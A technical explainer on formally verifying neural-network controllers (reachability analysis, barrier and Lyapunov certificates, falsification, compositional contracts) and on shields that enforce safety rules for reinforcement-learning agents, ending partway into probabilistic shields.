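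Bak and Tran did obtain a proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof covers a version of the system that rounds its inputs, and it checks for near collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so the check could miss a near collision. At speeds just below 1,000 feet per second, they again found a near collision when using the original networks.

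Researchers analyse a closed loop by computing all the states it can reach, looking for a boundary it can't cross, or searching for a run that fails.

### Computing every reachable state

Reachability analysis begins with the set of all states in which the system may start. A tool computes a set that contains every state the system can be in one control step later, and repeats this from each new set up to a time limit called the horizon. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe until the horizon. The exact sets usually have complicated shapes, so tools enclose them in simpler, larger ones. Each later step then starts from a set that is already too large, and the excess can accumulate.

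Take an invented robot that should follow a line. It is $x_k$ metres off the line at step $k$, and a small network tells it how far to move:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k, \quad u_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{ReLU}(-x_k) - \tfrac{1}{2}\text{ReLU}(x_k)$$

The network computes $-x_k/2$ in a roundabout way, so the robot halves its distance from the line at every step. It starts within 1 metre of the line and must stay within 2 metres.

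Suppose a tool bounds the network first and the movement afterwards. For $x_0$ between −1 and 1, the network's output $u_0$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the tool bounds $x_0 + u_0$ between −1.5 and 1.5. To reach the upper end, a robot 1 metre off the line would have to move another half metre away from it, which the network would never command. The tool includes this case because, at every step, it does not track how the output depends on the state.

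A better tool keeps the output as a function of the state. Even if it can only prove that $u_k$ is within 0.05 of $-x_k/2$, the bounds stay small, because the controller shrinks the old error faster than new error arrives:

| Step | True largest distance | Network bounded separately | Output kept as a function of $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.33 |
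| 5 | 0.03 | 7.6 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 57.7 | 0.10 |

With separate bounds, the tool reports a possible violation at step 2, although the robot is never in danger. If the tool splits the starting range into 100 pieces and follows each one, the error still grows by half at every step but takes about 11 more steps to reach the same size. Splitting takes much more computation when there are more variables, since ten pieces for each of six variables make a million starting sets.

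### What the reachability tools can prove

The annual ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition that deliberately doesn't rank its entrants, has a category for systems with neural network controllers. In 2025, as Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe, five tools attempted 12 benchmarks. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, report on the next edition, in which four of those tools returned to the same 12 benchmarks and got essentially the same results. The main change was speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on one double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. A selection of the 2026 results shows what is feasible:

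| System | State variables | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | proved by all four tools |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | proved by CORA and CROWN-Reach |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | refuted by three tools |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | proved by CORA and CROWN-Reach |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | proved by all four tools |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s | proved by CORA for a smaller starting set |
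| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | no proof for the full starting set |

In the cruise control benchmark, the car in front suddenly brakes, and the tools show that the car behind keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. The computation took at most about three seconds. In the quadrotor benchmark, the quadrotor has to climb to a given altitude and stay there, from any starting position and velocity in a small range. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. The controllers are all small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and each receives a short list of numbers rather than a camera image.

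The number of state variables doesn't explain which systems are hard to verify, since the quadrotor has three times as many as the two hard ones. The cart-pole controller, which balances a pole on a moving cart, acts every 0.02 seconds. A proof covering ten seconds therefore has to follow 500 decisions, compared with 50 for the quadrotor. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency makes the computed sets too large. CORA's proof covers only 40% of each variable's starting range, which amounts to under 3% of the starting set's volume.

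In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft must obey a speed limit that becomes stricter as it approaches its target. Simulated runs look stable, but the set that CORA computes explodes in size, as it does for the invented robot. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. Another reason may be that the spacecraft can start very close to the limit. At one corner of the starting set, it moves at 0.396 where the limit is 0.403, so a tiny overestimate is enough to spoil the proof. JuliaReach succeeds when the range of starting velocities is halved, which leaves a much larger margin at that corner.

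Training can make a system easier to verify, as it does for isolated networks. The two navigation controllers steer the same robot around the same obstacle. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other, the robust controller, was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one.

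Results also depend on seemingly minor modelling choices. In a pendulum benchmark, the controller normally computes a command every 0.05 seconds and holds it until the next one. Three tools proved that this system meets its specification. The fourth, immrax, models the command as changing continuously with the state, and in that model the same controller violates the specification.

### A boundary that the system can't cross

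A proof for five seconds says nothing about the sixth. A barrier certificate can cover all future time without computing any reachable sets. It is a function $B$ that assigns a number to every state. Let the closed loop follow the equation $\dot{x} = f(x)$, in which $f$ includes the effect of the controller. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, give three conditions:

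$$\begin{aligned} B(x) &\leq 0 && \text{for every initial state} \\ B(x) &> 0 && \text{for every unsafe state} \\ \nabla B(x) \cdot f(x) &< 0 && \text{for every state with } B(x) = 0 \end{aligned}$$

The expression in the last line is the rate at which $B$ changes as the system moves. $B$ is at or below zero at every initial state and above zero at every unsafe state, so a trajectory from one to the other would have to cross from $B = 0$ to positive values. No trajectory can do this, because $B$ is falling at every state where it equals zero.

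Suppose the invented robot's network now sets a velocity, so that $\dot{x} = -x/2$, and let $B(x) = x^2 - 2.25$. $B$ is at most −1.25 when the robot starts within 1 metre of the line, and at least 1.75 when it is 2 metres or more away. At a distance of 1.5 metres, $B$ is zero and changes at a rate of $2x \cdot (-x/2) = -2.25$. The robot therefore never gets 2 metres away from the line, however long it runs. The proof depends on $f$, so it no longer applies if the wheels slip and the robot moves differently.

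Lyapunov functions use the same idea to show that a system settles at a target state. The function $V$ is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory. If this holds throughout a region that no trajectory can leave, every trajectory that starts there converges to the target. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system converges, and a controller is more useful when convergence is proved for a larger part of it.

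### Training the controller and its certificate together

$B$ was easy to guess for the robot, but for most systems nobody can write down a suitable function by hand. Researchers therefore train a neural network as the certificate, often alongside a second one as the controller. The loss measures how badly the pair violates the conditions at each sampled state. For a Lyapunov function, one term of the loss is $\text{ReLU}(\nabla V(x) \cdot f(x))$, which is positive wherever $V$ rises. Training can reduce this term by changing $V$, or by changing the controller and therefore $f$.

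A loss of zero at the sampled states doesn't prove that the conditions hold at the states in between, so a solver has to check the entire region. If it finds a violation, that state is added to the training data and training resumes. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) builds its training set from randomly chosen states, violations that attack algorithms find with little computation, and counterexamples from an SMT solver. If the solver rejects a candidate, both networks are trained further.

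This loop works badly if the first candidates are poor, because new counterexamples appear faster than training can remove them. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) therefore first train a controller that nearly works. They choose samples from inside and outside the current estimate of the region of attraction, and enlarge the training domain as simulated trajectories explore it. Random sampling would mostly miss this region, since the one they eventually found for a cart-pole fills less than 1% of the training domain. They start searching for counterexamples and removing them only after this first stage.

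Li and colleagues report regions of attraction between 5 and 150,000 times larger by volume than those of earlier methods. For the final check, they extended the verifier α,β-CROWN to handle the derivatives in the Lyapunov condition. On the systems it could verify, the extended verifier was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, an SMT solver that researchers commonly use for this. The check leaves out a small area around the target because a trained $V$ is rarely exactly zero at the target and the condition fails somewhere nearby.

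If the system is subject to random disturbances, a certificate can bound the probability of failure. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar et al., 2026) uses a function $V$ that is never negative, is at most 1 on the initial states and at least $\beta$ on the unsafe ones, and falls on average until the system reaches its goal. If the system enters the unsafe set with probability $p$, the average of $V$ over all runs, measured when each run reaches the unsafe set or the goal, is at least $p\beta$. But the average started at no more than 1 and can't have risen, so $p \leq 1/\beta$. A certificate with $\beta = 100$ shows that the system reaches its goal safely with at least 99% probability.

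Kong and colleagues also avoid a separate check after training. They divide the state space into cells, compute bounds for each cell as a verifier would, and train on the worst violation that the bounds allow. When this loss reaches zero, the conditions hold everywhere. Kranzlmüller and colleagues do the same for barrier certificates, without training a controller. The number of cells grows quickly with the number of state variables, and Kong and colleagues' method is practical only up to about five variables.

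For systems with at least ten variables, the guarantee on the certificate is only statistical. With high confidence, the certificate's conditions hold everywhere except in a small part of the state space. The controller may still steer many trajectories through that part, where the certificate guarantees nothing.

### Searching for a failure

Many systems are too large for any of these proofs, and some include a simulator whose equations nobody can analyse. Falsification, the search for a violation in simulation, is still possible and works much better when the requirement can be scored numerically.

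The value, called robustness, is computed from the parts of the requirement. "The distance $d_t$ is at least 2 metres" has the value $d_t - 2$. "Always" takes the minimum over time, because the condition must hold at every moment, and "eventually" takes the maximum. "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" the larger. The run satisfies the requirement if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative.

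In the braking example, the car has to stop within 28 metres once the brakes act. If the road allows a deceleration of $a$, the robustness of a run that ends in a stop is $28 - 200/a$. A falsifier that tries $a = 8$ gets 3, and at $a = 7.5$ it gets about 1.3. The car is safe both times, but the robustness has dropped, so an optimisation algorithm tries a more slippery road. At $a = 7$ the robustness is about −0.6, which makes this run a counterexample. If the falsifier recorded only whether each run was safe, the first two results would be identical and would not show which direction to search.

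A badly scaled requirement can hide this information. Suppose $\Phi$ also requires the car's speed to drop below 0.1 metres per second within five seconds. If the car stops in time, this part has a value of 0.1. "And" takes the smaller value, so the falsifier gets 0.1 at $a = 8$, $a = 7.5$ and even $a = 7.2$, where the car has 22 centimetres to spare. The engineer has to choose how to scale metres against metres per second, because there is no natural conversion between them.

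Searching is harder when the car relies on a camera, because a simulated camera image has millions of numbers. *Principles for Verified Learning-Based CPS* (Seshia, 2017) describes a way to narrow the search. A falsifier analyses the braking system twice, first assuming that the image classifier is always right and then assuming that it is always wrong. If an obstacle stands well away from the road, the car is safe in both analyses. If someone steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second, the car can't stop in time in either. Only the scenes where the two analyses disagree are worth rendering as images. A second program explores those scenes by varying the brightness and the position of the car ahead. It found errors in a widely used classifier, including one that may not matter and another that Seshia calls a real hazard.

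Researchers at Berkeley, including Seshia, later built general tools for this kind of search. Scenic is a programming language for describing scenarios. A short Scenic program might put a parked van at a random place along the kerb and a pedestrian somewhere behind it, and require that the two don't overlap. Each time the program runs, it produces a concrete scene for a simulator. The VerifAI toolkit connects such a program to the system under test. It simulates a scene, computes the robustness of the run, uses the result to choose the next scene, and records the failures so that engineers can analyse them or retrain the network. Because these failures occur in a simulator, engineers still have to find out whether the real car would fail in the same way.

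### What it means to find nothing

Bak and Tran's study allows an unusual check on random testing because it established by other means that the system was unsafe. They simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters each. A batch averaged 17.07 near collisions when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but 0.07 when the altitude difference was changing. The lower average amounts to about seven near collisions in 150 million runs, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none.

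An engineer who had run only one of those clean batches could still have validly concluded, with 95% confidence, that fewer than two in a million encounters end in a near collision. If a random encounter ends in a near collision with probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $N$ independent runs is $(1-p)^N$, which is about 5% when $N$ is 1.5 million and $p$ is two in a million. The conclusion would have been correct, since the actual rate was about one in 20 million. But it applies only to encounters drawn from that distribution, where every speed and angle is equally likely, and real air traffic is different. It also doesn't imply that the system is safe in every encounter.

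A directed search doesn't support even a claim of this kind. The optimiser chooses each run based on earlier ones, so the runs aren't independent samples and their number can't be put into the formula. If the search finds no unsafe run, we know only that the runs it tried were safe. This result may increase an engineer's confidence if the same search has found planted errors in similar systems, but that confidence rests on a judgement about the search method and can't be stated as a probability.

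A finite number of runs can prove that a system is safe if there is a known limit on how quickly the robustness can change. In the braking example, the robustness changes by less than 3.6 for each unit of $a$ between 7.5 and 8. Every value of $a$ in this range is within 0.25 of an endpoint, so the robustness there is at most 0.9 lower than at that endpoint. The robustness at the two endpoints is 1.3 and 3, so it stays positive and the car is safe throughout the range. For a network that reads images, a usable limit on the rate of change is much harder to find.

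### Combining proofs about the parts

Instead of analysing the whole system at once, one can prove a separate assume-guarantee contract for each component. For the braking car, three contracts could look like this:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | a stationary obstacle is in the camera's view | reports it at a distance of at least 40 metres |
| Controller | the report arrives at 40 metres or more, and the speed is at most 20 metres per second | commands full braking in time for the brakes to act within half a second |
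| Brakes | the command arrives, and the road has enough grip | slow the car by at least 7.2 metres per second every second |

The car then needs 10 metres to react and 27.8 to brake, which leaves 2.2 metres, so $\Phi$ holds. The combination is valid because each assumption is either another component's guarantee or a condition on the environment $E$, such as the grip of the road. If the manufacturer replaces the brakes, engineers have to prove only the contract for the new ones.

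In a closed loop, the components' assumptions can be circular. Suppose one component guarantees that its output $x$ is 0 if $y$ is 0, and another guarantees that its output $y$ is 0 if $x$ is 0. Both contracts also hold when $x$ and $y$ are both 1, so together they don't prove that either value is 0. The circularity is harmless if each guarantee refers to the next time step and both values start at 0, because both are then 0 at step one, therefore also at step two, and so on.

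Theories for combining components in this way exist for digital circuits and embedded systems. The 2017 revision of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* noted that none existed yet for systems based on AI. One reason is that nobody can prove the perception contract without a definition of an obstacle in terms of pixels, and no such definition exists.

Testing can at best show that the network satisfies its contract most of the time, and such guarantees weaken when combined. If three components each satisfy their contracts with a probability of 99%, adding their chances of failure shows that all three do so with a probability of at least 97%, whether or not their failures are related. But a camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 in an hour, and if each has a 1% chance of an error, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 360 on the probability of at least one error.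 This is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Multiplying the probabilities of success instead would require the errors to be independent, but a network that misses a pedestrian in one picture will probably miss her in the next.

Controllers with a few physical inputs avoid the problem of defining a pedestrian, but a precise contract for one can still be too weak to guarantee safety. For example, a verifier can check that an ACAS Xu network commands a turn when the intruder is straight ahead, but this does not guarantee that the aircraft stay apart. A strong enough contract would have to list, for every state, the advisories after which the aircraft can still avoid a collision. Compiling that list requires analysing the network's advisories together with the motion of the aircraft, which is the closed-loop problem that the contract was supposed to avoid.

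## How does a shield keep a learning agent from breaking a safety rule?

A shield lists, for every state, the actions after which the system can still avoid a violation. A contract for the ACAS Xu networks would need the same kind of list. A program computes the shield's list from a safety specification and a model of the environment, without inspecting the network, and enforces it while the system runs. The network can still output an unsafe action, but the shield stops that action from reaching the aircraft. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the network's size or how it was trained.

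### From circuits to learning agents

Shields were originally designed to correct faulty hardware. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed attaching an extra component to circuits too complex to verify. The component monitors the circuit's inputs and outputs and instantly corrects any output that would violate a critical property. A program can construct it even when model checking the circuit is infeasible, because the construction requires only a few critical properties, not the circuit's design. A later article with the same title (Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017) also studied what happens after a correction. One of its two kinds of shield guarantees that the circuit regains control within a finite time.

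In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017; conference version 2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues put a shield around a reinforcement learning agent instead of a circuit. A circuit designer hopes the shield will rarely have to act, but a learning agent makes mistakes routinely, so its shield has to act often from the start. The agent can learn something that nobody knows how to specify, such as how a particular driver weighs speed against a smooth ride, while the shield can enforce a rule that is easy to write down, such as not running red lights.

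### A game against the worst case

In a made-up example, a car drives towards a wall. It is $d$ metres from the wall and moves at $v$ metres per step. At each step it brakes (lowering $v$ by 1, but never below 0), holds its speed, or accelerates (raising $v$ by 1), then moves at its new speed. It crashes if $d$ drops to 0 or less.

A shield must block actions that make a later crash unavoidable, as well as those that cause one in the next step. At $d = 6$ and $v = 2$, accelerating takes the car to $d = 3$ with a speed of 3. The car hasn't crashed yet, but even if it then brakes as hard as it can, it moves to $d = 1$ and then crashes at $d = 0$.

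A shield finds such states by working backwards. The algorithm starts with the unsafe states, here all those with $d \leq 0$. It marks a state as dangerous if every available action leads to a state that is unsafe or already marked. It repeats this until a round adds no new states. For a car with a top speed of 4, it marks these distances:

| Speed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Smallest safe distance |
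|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | none | none | none | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | none | none | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 3 | none | 4 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 6 | 7 |

The fourth round adds nothing, so the algorithm stops. The last column agrees with a direct calculation. A car that brakes at every step covers $(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1 = v(v-1)/2$ metres before it stops, and at least 1 metre has to be left over. A state is therefore safe when

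$$d \geq 1 + \frac{v(v-1)}{2}$$

The safe states make up the winning region, and the shield allows an action only if it keeps the car in that region. At $d = 6$ and $v = 2$, braking leads to $d = 5$ at speed 1, where the car needs 1 metre to stay safe, and holding leads to $d = 4$ at speed 2, where it needs 2. The shield allows both. Accelerating leads to $d = 3$ at speed 3, where the car needs 4 metres, so the shield blocks it. At the same starting speed, the shield allows all three actions if the car is 7 metres or more from the wall, and only braking if it is 2 or 3 metres away.

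Staying in the winning region is enough to keep the car safe because every state in it has at least one action that leads to another state in it. If a state had no such action, the algorithm would have marked it as dangerous. A car that starts inside therefore never runs out of allowed actions, and it can't crash because the region contains no crashes. A barrier certificate works in much the same way, but it applies to one particular controller, while the winning region works for any controller that chooses only allowed actions.

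So far, each of the car's actions has had only one possible outcome. In most systems the environment also affects what happens, so the shield's designers treat it as an opponent that tries to cause a violation, which creates a two-player safety game. In the delivery-drone example from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the game ignores the probability that the wind pushes the drone off course and lets the opponent decide when this happens. A state is now dangerous if, whatever the agent does, the opponent has a response that leads to an unsafe or dangerous state. The algorithm still takes time proportional to the size of the game.

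Suppose the road may be slippery, so the opponent can make a moving car slide an extra metre at any step. The smallest safe distances at speeds 2, 3 and 4 then rise from 2, 4 and 7 metres to 3, 6 and 10. At $d = 5$ and $v = 2$, the shield now blocks the car from holding its speed, even if the car skids only once in a thousand steps.

Some rules depend on what happened earlier. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Whether the agent may close the valve depends on when it opened it, so each state of the game has to record the phase of the valve rule as well as the water level. The 100 levels and six phases give 600 combinations. The game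 has 602 states because it adds one for all violations and one for everything the model rules out. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres.

### Safety and minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent with this kind of shield never violates the specification as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield never blocks an action unnecessarily.

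The safety guarantee follows from the argument about the winning region, so it requires the agent to start inside that region. If no safe action exists in the starting state, no shield exists, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* advises lowering the safety requirements where possible. The guarantee also ends as soon as the environment does something the model excludes. If the valve in the tank jammed open, or let in 3 litres per second, this would count as a win for the agent in the game, and the tank could overflow without contradicting the proof.

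To prove minimal interference, Alshiekh and colleagues consider an action that the shield blocks, after which the opponent can force a violation using only behaviour that the model allows. They construct an environment that fits the model and everything the agent has observed so far, and in which everything the model allows happens with positive probability. If the agent took the blocked action there, it would risk a violation no matter what it did afterwards. A shield that allowed the action would therefore be unsafe in at least one environment that it is supposed to cover.

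Whether an action is blocked "unnecessarily" therefore depends on the model. If the road is dry, the slippery-road shield still blocks holding at $d = 5$, even though holding would be harmless. A designer who knows more about the road can write a narrower model and get a more permissive shield, but the guarantee then covers fewer roads.

The two guarantees are compatible because whether an action is safe depends only on the states it can lead to, not on what the agent did before. This reasoning can fail once designers tolerate some risk, because several acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. Neither guarantee makes the agent useful, but a shield can prevent some task failures, such as a drone draining its battery before it reaches its destination.

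### Connecting the shield to the learner

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses one. The learning algorithm has to be able to use this list, typically as a mask that removes all other actions. Several standard algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and deep Q-learning, have masked versions.

A post-shield lets the agent choose any action, then replaces it if it is unsafe. This works with any learning algorithm, and even with a policy that has stopped learning. The designer has to decide what the replacement should be. If the car's post-shield always substitutes braking, an agent that keeps proposing to accelerate at $d = 6$ and $v = 2$ will never learn that it could have held its speed. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore suggest that the agent submit a ranking, such as accelerate, hold, brake, and that the shield carry out the highest-ranked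 safe action. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, also mention the option of picking the safe action that the agent values most.

When a shield replaces an agent's proposed action, it is less obvious which action should get the reward. Suppose the agent proposes accelerating, the shield makes the car hold its speed instead, and the environment returns a reward of 1. Holding produced that reward, so *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the executed action. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two options for the proposed action. The agent can record a penalty for accelerating and learn to avoid it without ever having crashed. Or it can record the reward of 1 for accelerating too, in which case it has no reason to stop proposing it, since "accelerate" and "hold" have the same effect in that state.

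In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training. An agent that received penalties will propose fewer unsafe actions, but it may still propose some. An agent trained with a pre-shield has never tried the blocked actions, so it has not learned their consequences.

Some learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy on a finite MDP. A shield preserves this guarantee because the shield and the environment together form another MDP. In the car's new MDP, "accelerate" at $d = 6$ and $v = 2$ has the effect of whatever action the shield substitutes. This argument only works if the shield always responds to a given situation in the same way or picks among the safe actions with fixed probabilities. Otherwise the rules of the environment would keep changing while the agent learns.

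The agent must also observe the shield's internal state. With the same amount of water in the tank, the shield may allow the agent to close the valve at one moment and forbid it at another, which looks arbitrary unless the agent can observe how long the valve has been open. Even then, the agent converges to the best policy that the shield permits, which may be worse than the best policy overall. Adding a shield also doesn't provide a convergence proof for an algorithm that lacked one.

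### Does a shield speed up learning?

In the experiments that Alshiekh and colleagues published in 2018, shielded agents usually learned faster. The tasks were small simulations, and a desktop computer needed less than seven seconds to compute each shield. In a maze modelled on Pac-Man, the shielded agent cleared the board from the first episode onwards. In another task, a simulated car with eight distance sensors learned to drive around a block faster with a shield. The shielded car never hit a wall, while the unshielded car was still crashing when training ended. In a water tank simulation, all the agents found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

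The 2025 drone demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar comparison with a newer learning algorithm. One version of the agent learned with PPO and a pre-shield, and the other learned without a shield. The agent has to steer a drone through a grid of buildings and deliver packages while a second drone moves through the same grid. The shield's model represents the second drone as an opponent that is trying to collide, so the guarantee holds however that drone flies. The agent receives a reward for reaching its target, a penalty for each safety violation and a small penalty for every step.

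Over five runs of about 120,000 steps each, the shielded agent never violated the safety rule. The unshielded agent eventually learned from its collisions how to avoid them. By then it earned about the same reward as the shielded agent, which had reached that level much sooner.

The speed-up isn't surprising, since the shield handles the hard part of the task, which is avoiding the second drone. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because only the shielded agent benefited from a hand-written model of how both drones can move. The result shows how much such a model helps a learner, but an unshielded agent that could plan with the same model might have done well too.

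Pranger and Könighofer report a larger difference in another grid world, where an adversary can catch the agent on its way to a goal. Their shield again assumes the worst about the adversary and permits no risk. In results averaged over five runs, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary effectively, and its reward stayed low.

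Shields can also hinder learning. Alshiekh and colleagues got their least favorable result on a 15-by-9 grid, where a robot had to visit several regions in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. They tried four shielded set-ups, in which the agent proposed either one action or a ranking of three, with or without penalties for unsafe proposals. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the optimal path. The shield enforced the same rule in all four set-ups, so this agent's success shows that the shield permitted the optimal path. The other agents therefore missed it because of how the shield interacted with their learning.

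Sometimes a shield blocks the best path. In a second drone demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the wind has a 5% chance of displacing the drone in each cell. One shield blocked every action that carried any risk of hitting a building within the next 20 steps. The agent learned to fly all the way around a building and earned a lower final reward than agents whose shields tolerated a small risk and let them fly between the buildings. Könighofer and her co-authors add that an agent may understand its task less well if it never sees an unsafe state, because such experience can help it generalise.

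### Large models and current tools

The algorithm's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the game, but the game can be enormous. If the invented car's distance can take 1,000 values and its speed 51, there are 51,000 states. Adding a second car of the same kind brings the number to $51{,}000^2$, or about 2.6 billion.

The main way to keep a shield's model small is to drop features that have no bearing on safety. For example, a drone's destination determines where the agent should fly but makes no difference to whether the drone hits a building. If there are 100 possible destinations, leaving them out makes the shield's model 100 times smaller. The agent can still learn from the full state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* puts the state of the art at environments with billions of states and warns that real applications may demand far more. The models used to build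 the shields may be much smaller than the environments.

Tempest, the tool that computed the shields in the drone demonstrations, builds on the model checker Storm. Pranger and Könighofer know of no other tool that computes shields for probabilistic environments. Tempest users previously had to extract a table of allowed actions from its output and write their own code to connect the table to a learning algorithm. In 2026 Pranger and Könighofer released TempestPy, a Python library that does this for them. The user supplies a model, a safety property and the highest acceptable risk, which is zero for an absolute guarantee. The library computes the risk of every action in every state before training begins, then wraps the learning environment in a pre-shield or a post-shield.

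The user normally also writes a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the shield's model. The guarantee depends on this function, since a wrong translation makes the shield look up the wrong state. For grid worlds built with a companion library, MiniGridSafe, the software generates a matching model and no translation is needed. For any other environment, someone has to write the model, which can take a lot of effort and expertise. Tempest also stores every state individually, and Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that this restricts it to small state spaces. They plan to add methods that represent many states at once.

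The finished shield is usually a lookup table covering thousands of states, too many for an engineer to review by reading. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) generate small decision trees that explain the table's entries. In their example, a car is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and an operator asks why the car may not keep its speed. One tree shows that only braking is safe when the obstacle is less than 5 metres away. If the operator wants more detail, another tree shows that keeping speed would take the car to position 5, and from there it would hit the obstacle within two steps even if it braked. Explanations like these could help an engineer notice a mistake in the model, but the software derives them from that same model and can't detect the mistake itself.

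### Continuous states and actions

Real distances and speeds are continuous. One way to deal with this is discretisation, which divides the range into cells and treats each cell as a state. To keep the guarantee, the model has to let the opponent choose any cell that the car could reach from anywhere in its current cell.

Suppose the invented car's distance from the wall can be any real number, the cells are 2 metres long, and the car needs more than 3 metres to stop at speed 3. If the car is 7.5 metres from the wall at speed 3 and holds its speed, it will be 4.5 metres away and can still stop. But the shield uses only the car's cell, which runs from 6 to 8 metres, so it must allow for the car being anywhere from 3 to 5 metres away after holding. That range overlaps the cell from 2 to 4 metres, which is dangerous at speed 3 because a car at 2.5 metres can't stop. The shield therefore blocks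 the car from holding its speed. Cells 1 metre long would allow it, but would double the number of states.

Other methods work with real numbers directly. The early hardware shields handled only true-or-false signals, and Wu, Wang and colleagues extended them to real-valued signals in *Shield Synthesis for Real*. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also lists Uppaal Stratego, a tool that can compute pre-shields for systems in continuous time.

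In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Kim, Corsi and colleagues write the safety rules in a temporal logic that includes arithmetic on real numbers. Before deployment, a solver checks that the rules are realizable, meaning that in every situation they cover, there is at least one action that satisfies them all. While the robot runs, the shield tests each proposed action against the rules. If the action breaks one, an optimiser can look for the closest safe action. Kim and colleagues leave open how to compute these replacements fast enough for real-time use.

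Their main test is a simulated robot that has no map and measures its distance to obstacles with lidar beams. One rule forbids it to turn right if certain beams detect an obstacle that is too close. The collision rules look only one step ahead, which would not be enough for the invented car but is enough for this robot. In their model, each action directly sets how far the robot turns and moves, so it carries no speed into the next step and can always stay where it is.

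Kim and colleagues also added a rule against repeating a recent action in the same place, to keep the robot from going round in circles. This rule can conflict with the others and leave the robot with no allowed action. In one configuration, no conflict occurred in 500 test episodes, but the solver showed that one was possible.

The researchers then tried the shield on policies of varying quality, with 500 runs for each. Without a shield, two well-trained policies reached the target in 87% and 88% of runs and collided in 3%. With the complete shield, they had no collisions, and their success rates rose to 92% and 90%. In a much harder test, the researchers cut one of these policies off from its lidar data, and it collided in 78% of runs. The collision rules alone reduced that to zero, but the robot reached its target in only 40% of runs because it often moved back and forth in front of an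 obstacle until time ran out. With the rule against repetition and the optimiser added, it reached the target in 69%.

In that last configuration, the blind policy still collided in about 1% of runs, even though its shield had passed the realizability check. Kim and colleagues attribute these collisions to the limited number of lidar beams and expect more beams to prevent them. The solver had checked that some action always satisfies the rules, but the rules refer only to what the beams measure, and an obstacle can fit between two beams.

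## What can a shield guarantee when some risk is unavoidable?

Kim and colleagues' robot sometimes collided because an obstacle could fit between its lidar beams. A designer could add such misses to the shield's model, but a worst-case shield would then block almost every movement, because the beams might miss an obstacle at any step. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the same dilemma for sensors and actuators in general. They fail rarely, but a model that leaves out failures is too optimistic, and one in which they always fail is too pessimistic to be useful.

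*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a worst-case shield can block. One test environment is a 5-by-3 grid with a pit and some slippery cells. An agent trained only to collect reward falls into the pit in 12.5% of runs. The worst-case shield prevents every fall, but it blocks 98% of the actions the agent proposes. If the operator could accept a fall in one run out of ten, most of that blocking might be unnecessary.

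### Putting a limit on the risk

Unlike a safety game, a probabilistic shield uses the probabilities in the MDP. It has two settings, a horizon of $h$ steps and a risk limit $\varepsilon$. The shield allows an action if the agent could still keep the probability of a violation within $h$ steps at or below $\varepsilon$ after taking it.

To compute this, let $x_h(s)$ be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps that any policy can achieve from state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is unsafe. For every other state, $x_0(s) = 0$, and

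$$x_h(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, x_{h-1}(s')$$

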